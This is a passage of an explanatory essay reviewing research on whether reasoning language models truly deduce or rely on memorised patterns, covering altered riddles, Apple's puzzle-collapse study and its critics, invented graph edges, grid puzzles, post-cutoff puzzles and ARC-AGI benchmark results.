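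The conclusion about the blue car follows because, in textbook logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. In the standard logic of permission, "you may have cake or fruit" is true even if only the fruit is allowed, so the conclusion about the cake does not follow.

Two of the four reasoning models came from OpenAI's gpt-oss series, one from the Olmo 3.1 series and one from the Qwen3 series. All four were almost perfect when the two standards agreed, but they almost never agreed with everyday judgement on arguments like the one about the blue car. Given the premise that the Eiffel Tower is not in London, a Qwen3 model accepted the conclusion that if the Eiffel Tower is in London, then Socrates was born in Greece. It reached this answer by rewriting the conditional as "not P, or Q" and applying the rule correctly.

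Ozeki and colleagues measured the preference on a scale from −1, for always following everyday judgement, to +1, for always following formal logic. When told to answer by everyday intuition, no model scored much below −0.65, and the two gpt-oss models stayed near 0. When told to use strict formal logic, almost every model scored close to +1. Models without reasoning training were often closer to everyday judgement when they wrote out their steps, but they too mostly followed logic on the blue car pattern.

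The Qwen3 model's answer about Socrates is correct by the definition of deduction. Its form is valid despite its absurd content, and the model followed the form, as the procedure hypothesis predicts. Ordinary associations between the Eiffel Tower and Socrates could hardly have produced that answer. However, introductory logic courses teach the rule it applied, so the model may have recognised a standard exercise.

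The wording of the question encouraged this, because "Determine whether statement B follows from statement A" sounds like a logic exam question. Many logicians would have given the same answers. The everyday labels come from the logic and linguistics literature, and the researchers have not yet checked them against the judgements of many people. The clearest finding is that the models had trouble changing standards when told to. They seem to look for a trick when a question is phrased as a riddle and to apply formal logic when it is phrased as an argument, whether or not the user wants that.

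### Misprints and published variants

A person who heard the cowboy riddle with the wrong day might assume the speaker misspoke and give the usual answer. People also rarely ask what to call a fly with wings unless there is a catch. A model that learned from human conversation may make the same assumptions, which are often sensible for a chat assistant. Experiments that ask models to prove false theorems are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a model may assume that a false theorem is a misprint of a true one.

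Malek and colleagues found that o1 and other models sometimes gave the solution to the original puzzle without acknowledging any change, which suggests that they were not knowingly correcting a misprint. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes o3 and Qwen3-32B overriding changed conditions in contest problems and famous puzzles, and argues that reasoning models do this even when they have fully understood the conditions.

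Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, dealt with ambiguity by rewording a puzzle whenever a model found an unintended but logically valid answer. On their 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, eleven models from mid-2025 or earlier still did much worse than people. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap.

Some failures, such as those on the question about Alice's brother, involve no famous text that a user could have miscopied. Another example comes from *BrainBench* (March 2026), a test that includes questions about whether to walk or drive to nearby places such as a car wash. Walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but the car has to be there to get washed. Models averaged only 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint like this.

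Training on published variants has the opposite effect and makes models look better than they are. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after the problem about Alice's brother became public. The model solved the original and a version with Bob in place of Alice almost every time, but its accuracy dropped sharply on an unpublished version that mentioned both. Nezhurina and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still failed on the version with Alice and Bob. Training on leaked examples can therefore produce results like Claude's, but the experiment doesn't show that this happened with Claude.

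The chameleon unpuzzle has been online since 2025, so a newer model that solves it may have learned the altered puzzle as a second template. The experiments on models from 2026 avoid this problem by using new material, but the most recent commercial models they test date from the first half of that year. *The Riddle Riddle*, which tests the strongest of these, ran its models without their thinking mode.

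## Puzzles with stated rules, made longer or new

A model that gives the original answer to an altered riddle may have treated the change as the user's mistake. That explanation is less plausible for puzzles that state every rule and contain no trick. A program can also generate these puzzles at any size and check every move of a solution. Testing longer puzzles then shows whether accuracy falls gradually, as errors accumulate, or suddenly, at lengths beyond the solutions the model has memorized.

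### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper published in June and revised in November. The team used puzzles because they could not interpret scores on mathematics contests. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 contest, so the models may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training.

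They used the four types of puzzle that Mannem and colleagues later gave to small models, and made each one harder by adding pieces.

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks | $2^n - 1$ moves | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping, $n$ pieces of each colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, $n$ actors with their agents | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
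| Blocks World, $n$ blocks | Roughly proportional to $n$ | By 30 blocks |

Each prompt gave the rules and asked for the full list of moves. The models had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out the moves one at a time. It accepted any legal route to the goal, not only the shortest, but an attempt failed if it included a single illegal move.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a chain of thought, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did at least as well and used fewer tokens. In one trace for a tower of two disks, Claude found the three-move solution straight away and then repeated it six times. The reasoning versions did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, but both versions scored zero on large ones. OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller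 model trained on R1's traces also fell to zero, each at a different puzzle size.

The traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, then shortened near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far these models can benefit from more thinking. The cause may be simpler. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply from the same month, reports that on large puzzles the models stopped working out each position and went straight to the final list of moves, which would shorten the traces whether or not the models had reached a limit.

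The researchers also put a solution procedure in the prompt for two of the puzzles. This hardly changed accuracy, which still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, even though following a procedure should be much easier than finding one. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as planning them.

The Tower of Hanoi result is hard to dispute, though the models probably already knew the procedure. It appears in many programming textbooks, and Claude recited it unprompted in the two-disk trace. The researchers answered this objection by pointing to Checkers Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. But the procedure they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. It does not tell the solver which move to make, and carrying it out by hand can take far more steps than the solution's 24 moves.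 Only the Tower of Hanoi test therefore required the models to follow a procedure that specifies each move.

### Small errors in long solutions

A tower of ten disks needs $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ moves. If a solver gets each move right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, it solves the whole puzzle in $0.999^{1023}$, or about 36%, of attempts. If the probability is 0.99, it succeeds about once in 29,000 attempts.

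| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 7 disks (127 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% |

A solver that knows the procedure perfectly but slips once in a hundred moves will almost certainly score zero on ten disks in 25 attempts. The same is true of a solver that knows only the memorised solutions for up to seven disks, so a collapse to zero on large puzzles doesn't show which kind of solver produced it.

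The shape of the decline is more informative, because it implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move rose as the towers grew. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks and close to zero with eight, a steeper drop than a constant error rate could produce. A solver that completes 95% of five-disk towers makes about one error in 600 moves, and at that rate it should still complete about 66% of eight-disk towers. Claude's first illegal move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50, which also implies a higher error rate, of at least 2%.

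The rising error rate fits approximate retrieval, because written-out solutions are common for small towers and rare for large ones. But a model that carries out the steps unreliably could show the same rise if larger towers are harder to keep track of. The small T5 model's moves in Block World also became less accurate as the board became more crowded.

Shojaee and colleagues put more weight on the fact that Claude sometimes made an illegal move within the first 50 moves with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. They consider this inconsistent with following a procedure, but single runs can't establish that. A solver with a constant 1% chance of error per move makes its first mistake within 50 moves in 39% of runs and gets past move 100 in 37%, whatever the number of disks.

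The researchers' reply to the objection about accumulating errors doesn't settle the matter either. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the researchers ran R1 with the randomness turned off. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. If anything, randomness helped, since R1 solved 18% of eight-disk towers with it and none without it. This rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still choose a wrong move.

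### Output limits, impossible crossings and code

Lawsen's reply, most of which Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote, raises several objections to Apple's design. The first, which Lambert also raised, is that some answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for twelve disks takes some 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. The models therefore could not solve towers of thirteen or more disks, and the revised paper leaves them out.

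A token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, because the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models cut their answers short by choice. In one case, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Some attempts may have failed that way, but cutting an answer short doesn't explain an illegal move 40 moves into the list.

The objection to River Crossing was more serious, because some of the puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that with room for $k$ people in the boat, $N$ pairs can cross only if $k \ge 4$ or $N \le 2k - 1$. Apple's boat held three for the larger groups, so at most five pairs could cross. The first version of Apple's paper included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every attempt as a failure, so a model that correctly reported that the task was impossible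 would have scored zero.

The revised paper drops those groups. The researchers considered a boat for four but decided it would change the puzzle too much. That seems right, because with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can come back, repeatedly, without anyone being separated from their agent.

The failures with three pairs still stand, and the length of the solution doesn't explain them. The solution takes 11 crossings, and the models typically broke a rule by the fourth. Six people and a boat can be distributed between two banks in only 128 ways, 44 of which obey the rules, so a solver could list them all on one page. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of the larger crossings. Lawsen's explanation for such contrasts between puzzles is that the Tower of Hanoi requires many moves but no search, because a simple rule determines each move,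 while shorter planning problems can offer many choices at each step.

Claude's trace for two pairs suggests that it also had trouble with the rules themselves. The puzzle has two actors, here called Ana and Ben, and neither may be with the other's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude rejected a legal position, saying that Ben was with Ana's agent and without his own, although his agent was on the same bank. It then settled on a plan that leaves Ana with Ben's agent while her own is across the river, and wrote that this plan "fulfills all requirements". The prompt contained a correct solution to the two-pair puzzle as a formatting example, and a solver that simply looked for a match would have copied it. The researchers picked this single trace as an illustration, but it fits neither reliable deduction nor simple matching.

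Lawsen also questions the Blocks World prompt, quoting a version that asked for the minimum sequence of moves. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution, and the simulator accepted either. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

The last objection is that listing moves is the wrong test. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, but ran too few trials to give a firm figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one is not evidence of reasoning. They have a point about the Tower of Hanoi, since a model can recall the program. A correct program for a puzzle that nobody has programmed before would be much better evidence, and they accept that code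 is a useful test in that case.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests and also found that models began to have trouble at around eight disks. It attributes this partly to the models' own limitations and only partly to the limits on output.

### Models released since

All the models in Apple's test date from early 2025 or before. In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", and added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. He blamed a training quirk that the essay does not explain, and the essay cites no data for his claim. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the four puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model.

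Results on other tasks suggest that the problem has shrunk but remains. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems built from circuits of adjustable depth. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems at depth 15 and Opus 4.8 solved six, but both models' accuracy collapsed at depths 127 and 255. Letting them write and run code prevented much of the collapse, which is what we would expect if the difficulty is carrying out many steps without a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5, so its failure at these depths shows that Bubeck's claim does not extend to every kind of long problem, though it may still hold for Apple's puzzles.

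Sudoku tests something different, because the answer is only 81 digits long and nearly all the work is in the search. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 very hard Sudokus and none of 200 hard mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of 50 Sudokus and 26% of 50 mazes, using an average of about 51,000 tokens per Sudoku. In 14 of its 23 failed Sudokus, it reached the output cap before giving an answer, and only three of the grids it returned broke a row, column or box rule. The old dispute about output limits therefore applies to the newest models too.

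Kambhampati calls the longest sequence of steps a model can follow its "inference horizon", and told Quanta that Apple had measured this. He thinks training on more examples has extended the horizon unevenly in newer models, mostly without teaching them the underlying algorithms. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory got results similar to Apple's, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

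### Edges that the prompt never listed

A model's failure on a long problem does not show which step went wrong. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, traced many failures to misread premises. They used graph colouring, in which the solver colours each point of a network so that no two connected points match. In one version of the prompts, the points were people choosing shirts for a party, and friends refused to wear the same colour.

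Suppose there are four guests and three colours, and everyone is friends with everyone else except Carol and Dave. The party can go ahead if Carol and Dave wear the same colour. A solver who wrongly believes that Carol and Dave are friends will conclude that the task is impossible. The deduction is valid, because the task would be impossible if they were friends, but it starts from a false premise.

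The main test had 500 networks of eight points, of which 306 could be coloured with four colours. The prompt listed every connection, or edge. Six reasoning models from five developers, all released between September 2024 and spring 2025, attempted each problem five times in each of two wordings. For nearly all of them, the most common mistake was calling a solvable problem impossible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this on more than a tenth of the solvable problems in the mathematical wording. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini made two errors of any kind in 5,000 attempts.

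When the researchers could see enough of the models' working, they searched it for edges that the prompt had not listed. They then checked whether "impossible" would have been the correct answer if those edges had existed.

| Model and wording | Wrong verdicts of "impossible" | Correct if the invented edges existed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, mathematical | 39 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, party | 16 | 15 |
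| Grok 3 Mini at low effort, mathematical | 143 | 17 |

Invented edges account for most of the errors of R1 and Gemini in these rows, but for few of Grok's. When the points were numbered 0 to 7, the models most often invented an edge between 6 and 7. In the party version, they most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two guests on the list.

A model's written steps may not have caused its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that used only the final answers. They generated solvable networks with no edge between 6 and 7 that would become unsolvable if one were added. Almost every model made more errors on these than on other solvable networks with the same number of edges. The invented edge therefore contributed to the wrong answers.

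They also retested an explanation from their own earlier work, that the models were bad at searching through possibilities. If so, the models should have made more errors on networks that are hard to colour without backtracking. Instead, o1-mini and R1 made fewer errors on these networks than on others with the same number of edges.

These results fit neither side's account neatly. A model that draws the right conclusion from the wrong network is doing something much like deduction, but it can't be trusted with a problem whose details matter. The bias towards the last two points may be a learned pattern, since a list of edges in numerical order often ends with the edge between 6 and 7. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest instead that the models confuse the prompt with their own earlier text, or represent the higher numbers poorly. The problem persisted on larger networks. With twelve points and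 six colours, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at high effort, erred in at most a few percent of attempts, and they most often invented an edge between 10 and 11.

### Planted errors in grid puzzles

In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (March 2026) went further and planted errors to see which ones did damage. Their 900 puzzles come from six families that each depend on a property of the whole grid. In Bridges, the solver links numbered islands so that each has the stated number of bridges and all are connected. In Loopy, the solver draws a single closed loop. The models received the grids as plain text and could not run code.

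| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 44% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58% | 37% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 35% | 9% |

None of these models solved a Loopy puzzle beyond the easy level. The hard grids are at most about twice as wide as the easy ones, but they require longer chains of deduction. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, so the scores understate what the best models of the time could do.

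The researchers used a language model to classify the mistakes in 750 traces. To find out which mistakes mattered, they took the beginning of a correct solution, inserted one type of mistake, and had a model continue. Committing too early to a wrong path lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on Bridges and on Undead, a puzzle about monsters and mirrors. Breaking a rule did about as much harm but appeared in only 2% to 7% of the traces. Repeating an argument was one of the most common patterns and had no measurable effect. The repetitions a critic could count in a model's trace, such as Claude's on the two-disk tower, may therefore not matter.

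Maniparambil and colleagues then gave a model access to a program that kept track of the board and reported facts such as how many bridges each island still needed. Accuracy on hard Bridges puzzles rose by 10%. A program that only redrew the current grid made performance worse, and instructions to plan ahead and backtrack did not help. They conclude that the main bottleneck is extracting the constraints from the grid rather than reasoning about them.

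The contrast between the two programs supports this, because both gave the model an up-to-date board but only one spelled out what the board implied. "Main bottleneck" is still a strong description, since the best model solved 44% of hard Bridges puzzles unaided and a gain of 10 percentage points would leave nearly half unsolved. The program that spelled out the implications also did a small piece of reasoning for the model by working out how many bridges each island still needed. Some of the trouble also comes from the format, because a language model reads the rows one after another and has to work out which islands are in the same column, which people see at a glance.

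Claude's false alarms in River Crossing, the invented edges, and the forgotten rules in Bridges are similar mistakes. In each case, the prompt contained the correct information, but the model failed to apply it correctly to the current position. A model could know a general procedure and still fail this way, but a reliable procedure would include checking each step against the stated rules.

### Puzzles posted after training ended

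Making a familiar puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi longer does not make it unfamiliar. Another approach is to use puzzles written after a model's training ended. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where users set problems for one another. They include riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles, and each has an answer that its author accepted.

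Users posted 254 of the puzzles on or after 1 May 2026. According to their developers, six of the nine models tested had no training data from after April. For the other three, training data ran into June, so those models may have seen the new puzzles. The main test used 255 puzzles, including 56 of the newer ones. These are the scores of six of the models:

| Model | Training data ends | Puzzles from 2014–2020 | Puzzles from May–June 2026 | Drop in points |
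|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | By April 2026 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | By April 2026 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | By April 2026 | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24 |

All nine models did worse on the newer puzzles, but this is weak evidence that they had memorised older answers. The standard error of each drop is about 8 points, and only the drops of Grok 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are more than twice that. Two of those three models have training data that extends into June, so lack of exposure to the newer puzzles is a poor explanation for their drops. The nine drops are also not independent findings, because all the models attempted the same 56 puzzles, which may have been harder. Six of the nine models also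 did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier, even though the older puzzles had been online for longer.

Scoring all 254 newer puzzles would reduce the standard error of each drop to about 5 points, enough to detect a large effect of memorisation but not a small one. However, many of them contain images, and only 85 are purely text. A larger sample would also not show whether the new puzzles are harder than the old ones. To find out, Sharma and colleagues would need people's success rates on both sets, or an otherwise identical model that was also trained on the new puzzles.

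The scores are more informative than the drops. GPT-6.1 Sol solved two-thirds of the newer puzzles without tools, and it can't have copied answers that did not exist when its training ended. But some puzzles may have been variants of older ones, and a new cipher usually works like an old one, so the model may still have adapted a familiar method. The puzzles that the site's users tagged as logical deduction were among the easiest for the Claude models and Kimi K3. Several of the 17 puzzles that no model solved hid information in the way the text was presented, so the solver first had to discover the rules.

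## Puzzles whose rules must be inferred

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019, does not state the rules of its puzzles, unlike the Tower of Hanoi. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on a harder version of the test, explains that each task is unique so that nobody can memorise it in advance. The rules draw only on elementary ideas, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

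ARC therefore tests induction followed by application, not deduction alone. Only the second step, applying the chosen rule to the new grid, resembles deduction.

Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. A very small task might look like this:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 2 5 2 2 | 5 |
| Second example | 1 4 7 | 4 |
| Test | 3 6 8 | ? |

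One rule that fits is "output the colour in the middle", which gives 6. A more complicated rule is to find the digits that occur least often and output the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In the first example, only 5 occurs once. In the second, all three digits occur once, and 4 is the second smallest. This rule also gives 6 for the test, so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver used. The input 7 3 5 would distinguish the two rules, because the first gives 3 and the second gives 5.

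### From 3% to over 90%

In a 2024 competition on the original tasks, now called ARC-AGI-1, the best program solved about 54% of a private set. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a different set (Beger, Yi and colleagues, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025).

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder at first, and the best models scored about 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 24% on private tasks at $0.20 per task. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

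These figures come from different conditions. Companies' models run on the companies' own servers and are tested on a "semi-private" set of tasks, while competition entries run offline on a fully private set. The 2026 competition results allow a fairer comparison. In *ARC Prize 2026*, an article for the news site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) reports that the best entry scored 91.25% on the private tasks in December, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

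### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. People have solved every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

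If a person finishes a level in 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. A model can therefore score low even on levels it finishes, and part of any rise in scores comes from finishing levels with less trial and error.

The best score at release was 0.37%, or 0.5% in the test designers' April revision. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also both scored below 1%. The models repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones such as Tetris and Sokoban, a plain case of matching by analogy. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as a possible version of Breakout, with bricks, a paddle and a ball, and wasted its moves on that theory.

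In another game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two facts to see that it had to aim the container before pouring.

Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
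| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures are from Faisal's article. A harness is the software that passes the game's state to the model and the model's actions to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

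Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% are therefore results for one model under two conditions, published together, and the gap between them does not show progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

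The size of the gap suggests that much of Astra's trouble on the standard harness came from failing to keep track of what it had learned. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". On the standard harness, a model retains only its written notes between moves. Human players kept their memories, so the adapter is arguably closer to their conditions.

Some harnesses supply part of the solution. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings available to every customer. OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with two such settings.

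### Right grids from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it, so Melanie Mitchell's team at the Santa Fe Institute also asked models to state the rule. They used ConceptARC, a collection of tasks that are easier than ARC's. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) says the collection was created partly because ARC itself might be too challenging to be useful. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, or 480 problems in all.

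Beger and colleagues gave the problems to three reasoning models from 2025, once as digits and once as images. The models had to return a grid and a rule in ordinary language. One researcher classified each rule, and a second reviewed the classification. "Intended" rules captured the designers' concept, "unintended" rules fit the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" rules did not fit the examples. When four people independently classified 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85%.

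For comparison, the team used data from an earlier experiment in which people saw the tasks as images, drew their answers and explained them. The models' results here are for medium reasoning effort, with the option of running Python code:

| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 28% |
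| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 19% |
| People | – | 73% | 7% |

The figures in the last column are for text, except those for people. o3's 27% consists of 21% unintended rules and 6% incorrect ones.

In one task, the intended rule was to give the colour in the middle. Claude instead proposed a convoluted rule about the second smallest digit, which fitted the examples and gave the right answer. In another task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This also fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid for the test.

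The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. About 19% of people's correct grids came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those grids raises the human figure from 7% to 9%, and counting them all as unintended or incorrect would raise it to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That extreme is unlikely. However, people also saw colours, so they had no digits to exploit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if given the tasks as text.

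An unintended rule still comes from induction, since it describes a real regularity in the examples, but it will fail when that regularity is a coincidence. The incorrect rules are more puzzling, because a model that followed a rule contradicting the examples should rarely get the grid right. The model may have been lucky, or it may have found the answer in a way that its stated rule did not describe. The researchers found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, but the model could have produced a matching rule after it had found the answer.

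When the puzzles were presented as images, the pattern reversed. Accuracy fell sharply, and o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the problems but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misread the picture, for example by getting the grid size wrong, even when they had recognised the concept. The share of correct grids therefore overstated how well the models grasped the concepts in text and understated it in images.

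In a smaller experiment on a newer model, GPT-5.2, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". This leaves every rule intact if the digits only stand for colours. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Approximate retrieval would produce a partial loss like this, and the researchers attribute it to overfitting to the usual digits. Punctuation marks may also be harder for a model to read in rows. Reassigning the digits to different colours would be a cleaner test, because the grids would still be written in digits.

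### Ten tests for each rule

A solver that uses an unintended rule may pass one test by coincidence but is less likely to pass ten. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. A program generated the tasks, and the researchers checked them by hand. The best of the eight open reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

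The model may have known the right rule for some of the 77% of tasks it didn't complete. If it knew the rule for every task and applied it correctly nine times out of ten, it would get all ten grids right in only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of tasks. If instead it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would complete about 1% of tasks. It completed 23%, so it evidently had a reliable method for some tasks and not for others, but the scores don't show how many failures came from incomplete rules and how many from misapplying correct ones.

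Mondorf and colleagues also recorded each model's internal activity after it had read a task's examples, and compared this activity across tasks. Tasks that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activity even when their rules differed. In Qwen3.5-27B, the activity for a task was closer to that for a task with the same operation than for one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Strict controls for visual similarity lowered this only to 72%. This suggests that the model represents something more general than the look of the grids, but the researchers have not shown that it uses these representations to find its answers.

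### General skill or practice with similar tasks

The rise in ARC scores could mean that models have become better at inferring unfamiliar rules in general. ARC Prize's interpretation is close to this. It found that Astra turned the games into compact symbolic notes and used them to track objects and plan sequences of actions. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, which random moves would not achieve. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals.

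The alternative is that developers have trained their models on many similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, warns that models can overfit even carefully built sets of fixed tasks as training data expands to target them. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require broad reasoning ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC data, in a few hours on one processor. It solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, with two attempts at each, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

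For the largest models, the evidence is less direct. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and has not explained the model's gain on that benchmark. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on data from the genre, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

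The two readings overlap, since practice on thousands of puzzles may teach a model a real method for finding rules, but one that works best on similar puzzles. Liu and colleagues found that training on ARC-AGI puzzles can even lower a model's mathematics scores, so skill at grid puzzles does not necessarily transfer to other reasoning.

Private test sets can rule out the simplest explanation for a high score, that the model has stored the answers. The fully private set does this best because entries run without internet access. *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for competitors, lists 120 tasks in that set and about 1,000 public training tasks in the same format. Even with the 120 kept secret, a developer can generate thousands more tasks like the public ones. Competition entries are built specifically for ARC, so the December 2026 winner's score of 91.25% on unseen tasks shows that it can infer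 new rules within the format, but not that it could do so elsewhere.

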